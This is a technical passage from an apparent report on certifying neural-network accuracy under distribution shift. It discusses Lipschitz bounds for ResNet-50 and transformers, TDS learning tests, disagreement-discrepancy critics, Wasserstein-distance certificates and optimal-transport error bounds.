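### How steep a trained network is

Even without these additions, the published lemma gives a bound on the steepness Λ of the whole network that is too large to be useful. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and are spread evenly over the layers, the absolute values in each layer sum to about 5,000, and 5,000⁴⁹ is about 10¹⁸¹. The lemma's factor √k raises the bound to 10¹⁸⁴.

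Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded Λ from above and below. Their upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. Their lower bound is the largest slope of the network found across many real images. For ResNet-50 and 200,000 ImageNet photos, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was about 10²⁷ before training, so much of it comes from depth alone.

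For the smaller ResNet-18, the slope was computed at every training photo, and the largest was about 279. This figure is inferred from random subsets of 400,000 photos, whose largest slope averaged 262, 6% below the value for the full set. If the slope of ResNet-50 is also in the hundreds, its upper bound is around 10⁴².

The table applies the degree formula for a general Lipschitz function, ℓ = ΛRk/ε, to these values, with the formula's constant set to one, R = 950 and ε = 0.1. The first layer of ResNet-50 has more units than there are inputs, so k is the number of inputs, 150,528. The third row comes from *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), where the ResNet-18 with the smallest Lipschitz value reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet.

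| Network and source of Λ | Λ | Degree ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sums of absolute weights (assumed mean 0.01) | 10¹⁸⁴ | 10¹⁹³ |
| ResNet-50, product of spectral norms | about 10⁴² | 10⁵¹ |
| ResNet-18, smallest value in the 2025 experiments | 52,500 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| ResNet-18, largest slope at a training photo | 279 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Any network with Λ = 1 | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁹ |

The measured slopes are for all 1,000 outputs together. The slope of the steepest single output could be smaller by a factor of at most √1000, or about 32.

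A slope measured at photos does not bound the slope elsewhere in the ball, but the theorem does not need that bound. The class F is only a benchmark, so a user may define it as all functions with Λ at most 279. The measurement then suggests that F contains functions about as good as a trained ResNet-18. The degree ℓ is still 4 × 10¹¹. For C = 1 and δ = 0.1, the factor (4C·log(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1) in the verification sample size then has about two trillion digits.

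### How much comes from crude norms

Most of the exponent comes from the looseness of multiplying the layers' spectral norms. This assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer's output is longest. For example, suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but together the layers stretch every vector by a factor of only 10.

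Inaccurate norms for single layers add to the problem. Overestimating the norm of each of 50 layers by 10% multiplies the final bound by 117. In tests on pretrained ImageNet networks, *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) found that small errors in single layers can cause major errors in the overall bound. Shallow networks are less affected. For AlexNet, an older and much shallower image classifier, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calculated a bound of only 2,510.

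Methods that analyse several layers jointly give much tighter bounds. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) did this with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. For an 18-layer residual network without convolutions, the upper bound was very close to the largest slope found by experiment, but the full method ran out of memory on two small convolutional networks on a laptop with 32 gigabytes.

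Khromov and Singh found several signs that the true steepness near real data is close to their lower bound. In a problem with two input features, they could check a million points across the whole domain. The lower bound was 136, the value from those points was 144, and the upper bound was 389. For ResNet-18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 photos with the steepest slopes. The slopes at the blended images were larger, but less than twice as large.

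Better norms could therefore reduce the degree from 10⁵¹ to about 10¹¹. A further reduction would need a better polynomial approximation than the general theorem provides, and a classical inequality of Bernstein limits how far that can go. If a polynomial of degree ℓ stays within b of some constant throughout the ball, its slope at distance r from the centre is at most

ℓ·b / √(R² − r²).

Suppose the network's output is a probability, and changing a photo by a distance s moves it from 0.1 to 0.9. A polynomial within 0.1 of the network must then rise by at least 0.6 over that distance, while its values stay between −0.1 and 1.1, so b = 0.6. A typical rescaled photo has length r of about 388, which gives

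ℓ ≥ √(950² − 388²) / s ≈ 870/s.

Adversarial examples are photos with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify them. If a change of length s = 1 (about 0.3% of a typical photo's length) is enough, every suitable polynomial has degree at least 870, and the factor in the verification sample has more than 4,600 digits. Crude norms thus account for most of the published bound, but removing them would not make the certificate practical for such a network.

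### Networks built to be less steep

Some architectures keep Λ at 1 by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained such image classifiers with one to two billion weights on ImageNet. The classifiers' weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and the product of the spectral norms is exactly 1. The purpose is to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the prediction.

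Λ = 1 means little by itself, because dividing any classifier's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with Λ = 1 that makes the same decisions. The division also brings the outputs closer together, so ε must shrink by the same factor, and the degree stays the same because it depends only on Λ/ε. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), one network with Λ = 1 correctly classified more than 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Another, trained so that its predictions also withstand small changes to the images, reached 74%. The second kind of network is easier to approximate because its output changes over longer distances, which lowers the minimum degree 870/s.

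### Transformers

Attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different words or image patches, doesn't fit the definition. It multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input to obtain scores, converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, and averages other vectors with these weights. Doubling the input quadruples the scores, so attention can become steeper without limit as inputs grow, even though softmax has a bounded slope. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that this slope is at most 1/2 and reports measured values of up to 0.4999 on attention scores from the language model GPT-2.

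On a ball of fixed radius, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound that grows with the square root of the sequence length. The kernel method could therefore cover transformers on bounded inputs, because its general theorem requires only a polynomial approximation. The moment method for unbounded data requires the polynomial's degree to grow no faster than almost linearly with the radius R. If the Lipschitz constant Λ grows like a power of R, as the products of inputs in attention suggest, the degree ΛRk/ε grows too fast for this method.

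Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, divides a vector by its standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, a tiny change in the input can change the output greatly, unless the implementation adds a constant to the divisor.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture to obtain a finite bound. They removed layer normalization, scaled the attention scores down, and replaced x + g(x) in the residual connections with a weighted average of x and g(x). After every training step they also limited the norm of each weight matrix. The table shows the results for networks with 145 million weights. Accuracy is the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that a network predicts correctly on internet text.

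| Norm limit per matrix | Bound on Λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unmodified network | none | 39.4% |

The network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ also needed four times as much training text as the unmodified one. On an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text, a network of about two million weights reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

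These bounds use a different norm from the degree formula. For a text of 1,024 tokens with 768 numbers per token, converting the norms gives a degree of about 6 × 10¹¹ for the first network and 6 × 10²⁷⁴ for the third. The larger degree is probably due to crude norms again. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the third network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unmodified network. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their bound is loose.

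### Photos and text as training data

The kernel test also assumes that A's inputs are hypercontractive. The standard examples of hypercontractive distributions are log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on the corners of a cube, and photos follow neither. Under a log-concave distribution, the midpoint between two inputs is at least as likely as the less likely of the two. The midpoint between two photos is a double exposure, which is much rarer than an ordinary photo.

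No sample can establish the condition either. Suppose a linear feature is non-zero only for photos with a certain colour pattern, which appears in one photo in 120 million. A sample as large as ImageNet has a 99% chance of containing no such photo. Yet the hypercontractivity constant C must be at least 52, by the same calculation as for the rare medical condition. Even for polynomials of degree 1, raising C from 1 to 52 multiplies the size of the verification sample by 52⁶, or about 20 billion. Text has many such rare features, because a large share of the distinct words in any collection occur only a few times.

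Even if photos were hypercontractive, the learner would probably reject them, because completeness requires identical input distributions, and photos from two sources differ in cameras, lighting, compression and choice of subject. For linear functions, with the kernel bound A = 2 and the coefficient bound B = 1 in the published threshold, the test with ε = 0.1 allows a ratio of 1.0001. If the photos seen in use were 0.01% brighter, with every pixel value scaled up equally, their mean squares would be 0.02% higher, and with enough data the learner would reject them. The tolerant learners do not cover networks like ResNet-50.

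### Certifying the network itself

An accepted certificate applies to a clipped polynomial that the learner fitted, but the user wants to deploy ResNet-50. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not say whether their test could certify a network trained by gradient descent. Their proof suggests that it could, with one small change. The argument that follows is inferred from their proof and is not a published result.

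Let g be the trained network, with its output clipped to the range of the labels. Train it on separate data, so that it does not depend on the samples used in the test. Then add g(x) to the list of kernel features φ(x) and run the ratio test on the longer list. The test covers all combinations of features at once, including the difference between g and the polynomial that stands in for the best joint function f\*. If the test passes, this difference is about as large at B as at A. The rest of the soundness proof goes through with g in place of the fitted polynomial and gives

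err(g; D′) ≤ err(g; D) + λ + about 4ε.

Here err(g; D) is the network's error on fresh labelled data from A, which anyone with such data can measure. Only f\* must come from a class that polynomials approximate, so the network g may contain attention, layer normalization or any other component.

The difficulty is then keeping λ small. If the polynomials are of practical degree, λ is the joint error of the best function they can approximate. For a yes-or-no question about photos where half the answers are yes, always predicting 0.5 has error 0.5, so the certificate is useful only if λ is well below 0.5. Because λ is the sum of the errors at the two sources, some function in the class would need an average error below 0.25. A linear function of raw pixels is very unlikely to achieve that for a question like "is there a dog?".

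Using the network's internal features as inputs would reduce λ. The last layer of ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 features. We can freeze the earlier layers, refit the last one by least squares to labels of 0 and 1, and let F be all linear functions of these features plus a constant. The refitted network then belongs to F, the degree is 1, and no approximation is necessary. The test compares two matrices with 2,049 rows, which an ordinary computer can handle.

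The threshold can also be looser. If the largest ratio of mean squares is ρ, distances between functions in F grow by at most √ρ from A to B, apart from sampling error, and

err(g; D′) ≤ err(f\*; D′) + √ρ·(err(g; D) + err(f\*; D)).

With the errors from the first section (0.10 for g, and 0.12 and 0.15 for f\*), a ratio of 1.5 raises the bound from 0.37 to 0.42. If the features were Gaussian, 200,000 photos from each source would give a largest ratio of about 1.33 without any shift, so a threshold of 1.5 would be realistic. But real features are not Gaussian, and a real shift could easily push the ratio above 1.5 in at least one of 2,049 directions. The network must not have seen the photos from A in training, because its features may behave differently on photos it was trained on.

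Frozen features can also hide a shift. If the early layers map two kinds of object at B to the same features, no linear function of those features can separate them. The error of f\* at B is then high, but the test may still pass because it uses only the features.

### No number without labels, and no implementation

All these bounds include the unknown error of f\* at B, so they don't give a numerical error rate even for an accepted network. Checking the network on labeled data from B would take fewer resources than any test for shift. With 1,000 randomly chosen photos from B and their correct labels, a user can estimate a classifier's error rate on B to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence, without any conditions on the network or on A.

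As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation of TDS learning on real data, for neural networks or for simpler classes. The theorems require too many samples for the algorithms to be run as stated. Anyone who chose smaller samples and a looser threshold by hand would need a new proof, such as the one sketched for frozen features, to keep the guarantee.

PQ learning, which can refuse to predict on individual inputs, started from an algorithm closer to ordinary practice. According to Klivans and colleagues, the original method of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues works even under extreme shift, but it calls a subroutine that finds the function in the class with the lowest training error. For deep networks, gradient descent could replace that subroutine and often reaches a low training error, but the guarantee no longer follows without a proof that this error is the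 lowest possible in the class.

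## Provable bounds that have been computed for deep networks

Researchers have computed error bounds under shift for networks such as ResNet-50, and theorems support some of these bounds. None of the bounds has all three properties of a TDS certificate, which assumes nothing about B's inputs, has a proven running time and holds whenever the learner accepts. Each theorem below lacks a different one of these properties.

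### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity. Let h be a trained classifier, and suppose a single function y\* gives the correct label of every input at both sources. For any other classifier g, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, g) = Pr_B[h ≠ g] − Pr_A[h ≠ g].

Disagreeing with y\* is the same as being wrong, so the error of h at B equals its error at A plus Δ(h, y\*).

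Nobody knows y\* at B. The method therefore trains a second classifier g, the critic, to agree with h on A's inputs and disagree with it on B's. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y\*, then

error of h at B ≤ error of h at A + Δ(h, g).

For example, if h is wrong on 10% of A's photos, and the critic disagrees with h on 3% of A's photos and 28% of B's, the bound is 35%.

With two classes, the search for a critic is ordinary training on relabelled data, where A's inputs get h's answers and B's inputs get the opposite answers. If both sources are weighted equally, a critic with error rate e on these labels has discrepancy 1 − 2e. With more than two classes, h's answer has no single opposite, so Rosenfeld and Garg designed a convex loss that pushes the score of h's answer below the average score of the other classes.

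The argument for the assumption is that nature did not choose y\* to make h look bad, whereas the critic's training does exactly that. The critic is a linear function of the network's last-layer features or of its logits (the raw class scores). The theorem adds a term for sampling error, which for n_A and n_B inputs and failure probability δ is

√((n_A + 4n_B) · ln(1/δ) / (2·n_A·n_B)).

At δ = 0.01 this is 0.107 for 1,000 inputs from each source and 0.034 for 10,000.

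Rosenfeld and Garg point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, up to sampling error. The theorem therefore proves only the sampling term and assumes everything about the shift. This explains the "almost" in their paper's title, and the case for the method depends on experiments.

### How often the bound held

The experiments cover 11 image datasets and the architectures ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. One dataset, which is close to the hospital example, contains tumour images, with hospitals 1 to 3 as the training source and hospitals 4 and 5 as test sources. Other shifts replace photos with sketches, satellite images with later ones, or familiar kinds of animal with new kinds.

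*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) later tightened the bound. Where inputs from A and B look alike, the critic is supposed to both agree and disagree with h on them, which can make it more pessimistic than necessary. Mishra and Liu train a third classifier to tell the two sources apart, and give less weight to inputs from B that look as if they came from A. Their bound also assumes that h's error rate in the region of overlap is no higher at B than at A. They used nearly the same image datasets and added one of online comments.

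The table shows results at δ = 0.01. The gap is the average difference between the accuracy the bound guarantees and the true accuracy.

| Inputs of the critic | Gap | Bounds that held |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 28 points | 100% |
| Logits | 15 points | 98.9% |
| Logits, without the sampling term | 8 points | 75.6% |
| Features, with overlap weighting | 25 points | 98.9% |
| Logits, with overlap weighting | 12 points | 93.4% |

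With logits, a network whose true error at B is 20% would typically get a bound of about 35%. Such bounds are loose, but they remained informative even where accuracy fell by 70 points. Part of the gap between the bound and the true error is due to small samples, since some test sets had only 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 0.18.

The original method's bounds held in 98.9% of cases. That is one failure in 90, close to the rate of about one in 100 that δ = 0.01 allows. With overlap weighting, 6.6% of the bounds failed, more than six times the permitted rate, although the failed bounds overstated accuracy by only 2.9 points on average. Mishra and Liu call the excess marginal, which understates it, and suspect that their classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

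The table leaves out networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which adjust the features until a classifier can no longer tell A from B. A critic with discrepancy Δ can tell them apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so this training also removes the critics that the bound needs, but not necessarily the errors. Rosenfeld and Garg derived this weakness from their assumption and confirmed it in experiments, where a quarter of the bounds computed with logits failed for such networks.

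A smaller critic class similarly gives a smaller bound, and eventually a false one. Rosenfeld and Garg saw this when they gave the critic fewer and fewer principal components of the features (the directions in which the features vary most). The critic's training slowed noticeably around the point where the bounds began to fail. They turned this slowdown into a warning score that needs no labels, but the score correlates only roughly with whether the bound holds.

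With labels from B, one can sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption held. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, Rosenfeld and Garg proved this for 55.7% using features and 25.7% using logits, at δ = 10⁻⁶. The other cases remain undecided. A user who needs the bound has no such labels and has to assume that the new shift resembles the ones already tested.

The bound also requires the labelling function to be the same at both sources. Mishra and Liu show that otherwise the joint error λ returns as an extra term. In the first section's example of flipped labels, the critic cannot detect the flip.

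### What a certificate would have to compute

Disagreement discrepancy is close to a quantity for which efficient certificates exist. The discrepancy from domain adaptation theory is the largest value of Δ(h, f) over all f in the class. In their 2024 paper on discrepancy testing, Chandrasekaran and colleagues localize it by restricting f to a set that depends on h. If this set contains the best joint function f\*, the error bound from the first section still holds without any assumption about a critic, because the maximum over the set is at least Δ(h, f\*). But a certificate needs a number that is at least as large as this maximum, and training a critic gives the discrepancy of one member of the set, which is at most the maximum. Even training to the exact optimum would not guarantee finding the maximum, because the convex loss gives only a lower bound on each critic's discrepancy, and the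 critic with the best loss need not have the largest discrepancy.

For linear critics and two classes, the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the relabelled data attains the exact maximum. Finding this classifier is NP-hard, as is computing the discrepancy in general. The proof by Chandrasekaran and colleagues concerns the global discrepancy, which compares all pairs of classifiers. But one classifier in their construction always gives the same answer, so the argument also works when h is fixed to that classifier.

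The maximum can be computed when the critic has very few inputs. Suppose a network has two logits, and the samples from A and B contain 10,000 photos in total. A straight line can divide 10,000 points in the plane in at most about 100 million ways, and a computer can try them all. Adding a sampling term that covers every line at once gives a true upper bound for linear critics on these logits. λ, which is now the joint error of the best linear function of the two logits, remains unknown. With 2,048 features, there are far too many divisions to enumerate.

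Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the search by using sandwiching polynomials to bound all critics at once. As in the filter that refuses single patients, the disagreement between h and f depends only on averages of h(x) times products of coordinates, up to the average gap between the polynomials. The test compares these averages at A and B. It also compares the ordinary moments, because matching them keeps the gap small at B. If the averages and moments match closely enough, Δ(h, f) is at most ε for every f in the class.

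The theorem requires sandwiching polynomials only for the class of critics. The classifier h can be any fixed yes-or-no function, including a trained deep network, and the theorem bounds its error at B by its error at A plus λ + ε. This is a published counterpart, for classifiers, of the regression argument inferred in the previous section.

The degree is again the obstacle. For linear critics on Gaussian features it is about 1/ε², or 100 for ε = 0.1 with constants set to one. There are about 10¹⁷⁴ products of degree at most 100 in 2,048 features. Ten logits give only 47 trillion, which is closer to feasible, but logits are not Gaussian. The test would also reject most real shifts, whereas the critic's method always gives a bound, though a larger one for those shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg give up unconditional soundness to bound every shift with a moderate amount of computation.

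### Certificates for every shift within a distance

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, keep soundness and restrict the shift. Their bound uses the Wasserstein distance r, the smallest average distance over which A's inputs must move to become B's inputs. Each input keeps its label as it moves. The classifier applies a random transformation to every input before it answers, for example a random change of colour balance. The theorem states that the accuracy of this randomised classifier at B differs from its accuracy at A by at most ψ(r). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

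ψ(r) = erf(r / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function.

The proof pairs each input at A with the input it becomes at B. Randomisation turns the two inputs into overlapping distributions, and the classifier's accuracy on these differs by at most the total variation distance between them. That distance is at most ψ(d), where d is the distance between the two original inputs. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) over all pairs is at most ψ(r).

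Suppose the randomised classifier is right on 90% of A's photos.

| Distance r | Largest loss of accuracy | Certified accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 4 points | 86% |
| 0.5σ | 20 points | 70% |
| σ | 38 points | 52% |

For colour shifts, one unit of distance doubles the intensity of one colour channel relative to the others. If the red values of all photos rise by 7%, r is about 0.1, and with σ = 1 the guaranteed accuracy falls by 4 points. The kernel test would have rejected a far smaller change in brightness.

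The theorem makes no assumption about the network, and the randomised classifier needs only one random copy of each input. Earlier bounds for Wasserstein shifts used the network's Lipschitz constant, but every method that can prove a value for this constant gives an enormous one for deep networks. Here the noise ensures that accuracy changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with the same kind of noise, and for hue the two were nearly equal. Certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network on the shifted images. The certificate also covers adversarial attacks, including ones that change some images more than others, as long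 as the average change stays within r. For shifts within the stated distance, the bound can fail only because of sampling error in the accuracy measured at A.

The user has to supply r, however, and the method does not use B's inputs. For colour changes, the distance between two photos is infinite unless one is a recoloured version of the other. If 1% of B's photos show something that no recoloured photo from A shows, r is infinite and the certificate guarantees nothing. The theorem has no λ because it assumes that each input keeps its label when it is shifted, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Kumar and colleagues thus restrict the test distribution, whereas the TDS definition allows any test distribution and therefore has to allow refusal.

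### Estimating the distance from data

One could try to estimate such a distance instead of assuming it. Many bounds under shift have one term for the change in the inputs and another for the change in the labels of a given input. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the second term has no definite value if B has inputs that never occur at A, because A then has no labels to compare. Their solution is to pair inputs through optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving A's inputs onto B's, and to compare the labels within each pair. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is

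error of h at B ≤ error of h at A + L_h·S_X + S_Y,

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, S_X is the transport cost, and S_Y is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. The transport cost includes a small entropy penalty with weight β, which makes the pairing unique.

If L_h = 2 and paired inputs differ by 0.1 on average and their labels by 0.05, then the error can rise by at most 0.25. The inequality holds for any shift, but finding values for its terms is difficult.

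Computing S_Y requires labels from B. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) computes it from labelled samples of both sources, but a user with such samples could measure the error at B directly. Without them, S_Y is unknown, like λ.

Estimating S_X requires no labels, but estimates from samples are far too high when the dimension is high. For example, if two samples of 10,000 points come from the same standard Gaussian distribution in 2,048 dimensions, the true distance is zero, but even the best pairing leaves the points about 60 apart. The error shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions, so halving it in this example requires 2²⁰⁴⁸ times as much data.

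Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between halves from the same source, and subtracting its effect. The corrected estimate is accurate in their simulations, but it can fall below the true distance, which may make the computed bound too low. Their convergence theorem for the corrected estimate applies only above an unspecified sample size and only for β = 0. The corresponding theorem for S_Y needs β > 0, and the experiments use β = 0.2. The inequality is proven, but no failure probability has been proven for the bound computed from it.

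The 2026 experiments cover three tasks:

- **Enzyme stability.** A small network with three layers and 20 input features learned from 60 enzyme families and predicted the stability of enzymes in 120 others. The bounds followed the errors closely and were generally just above them.
- **ColoredMNIST.** For a simple convolutional network on coloured handwritten digits, the bound tracked the test error over the course of training.
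- **PACS.** For ResNet-50 on 9,991 images in different styles, such as photos and sketches, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

In both image tasks, Chen and Xia treat the network's last-layer features as the inputs, so L_h is the Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer. This avoids the enormous Lipschitz constants of whole networks, but the distance S_X then depends on features learned in the same training. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, the same dimension as the Gaussian example.
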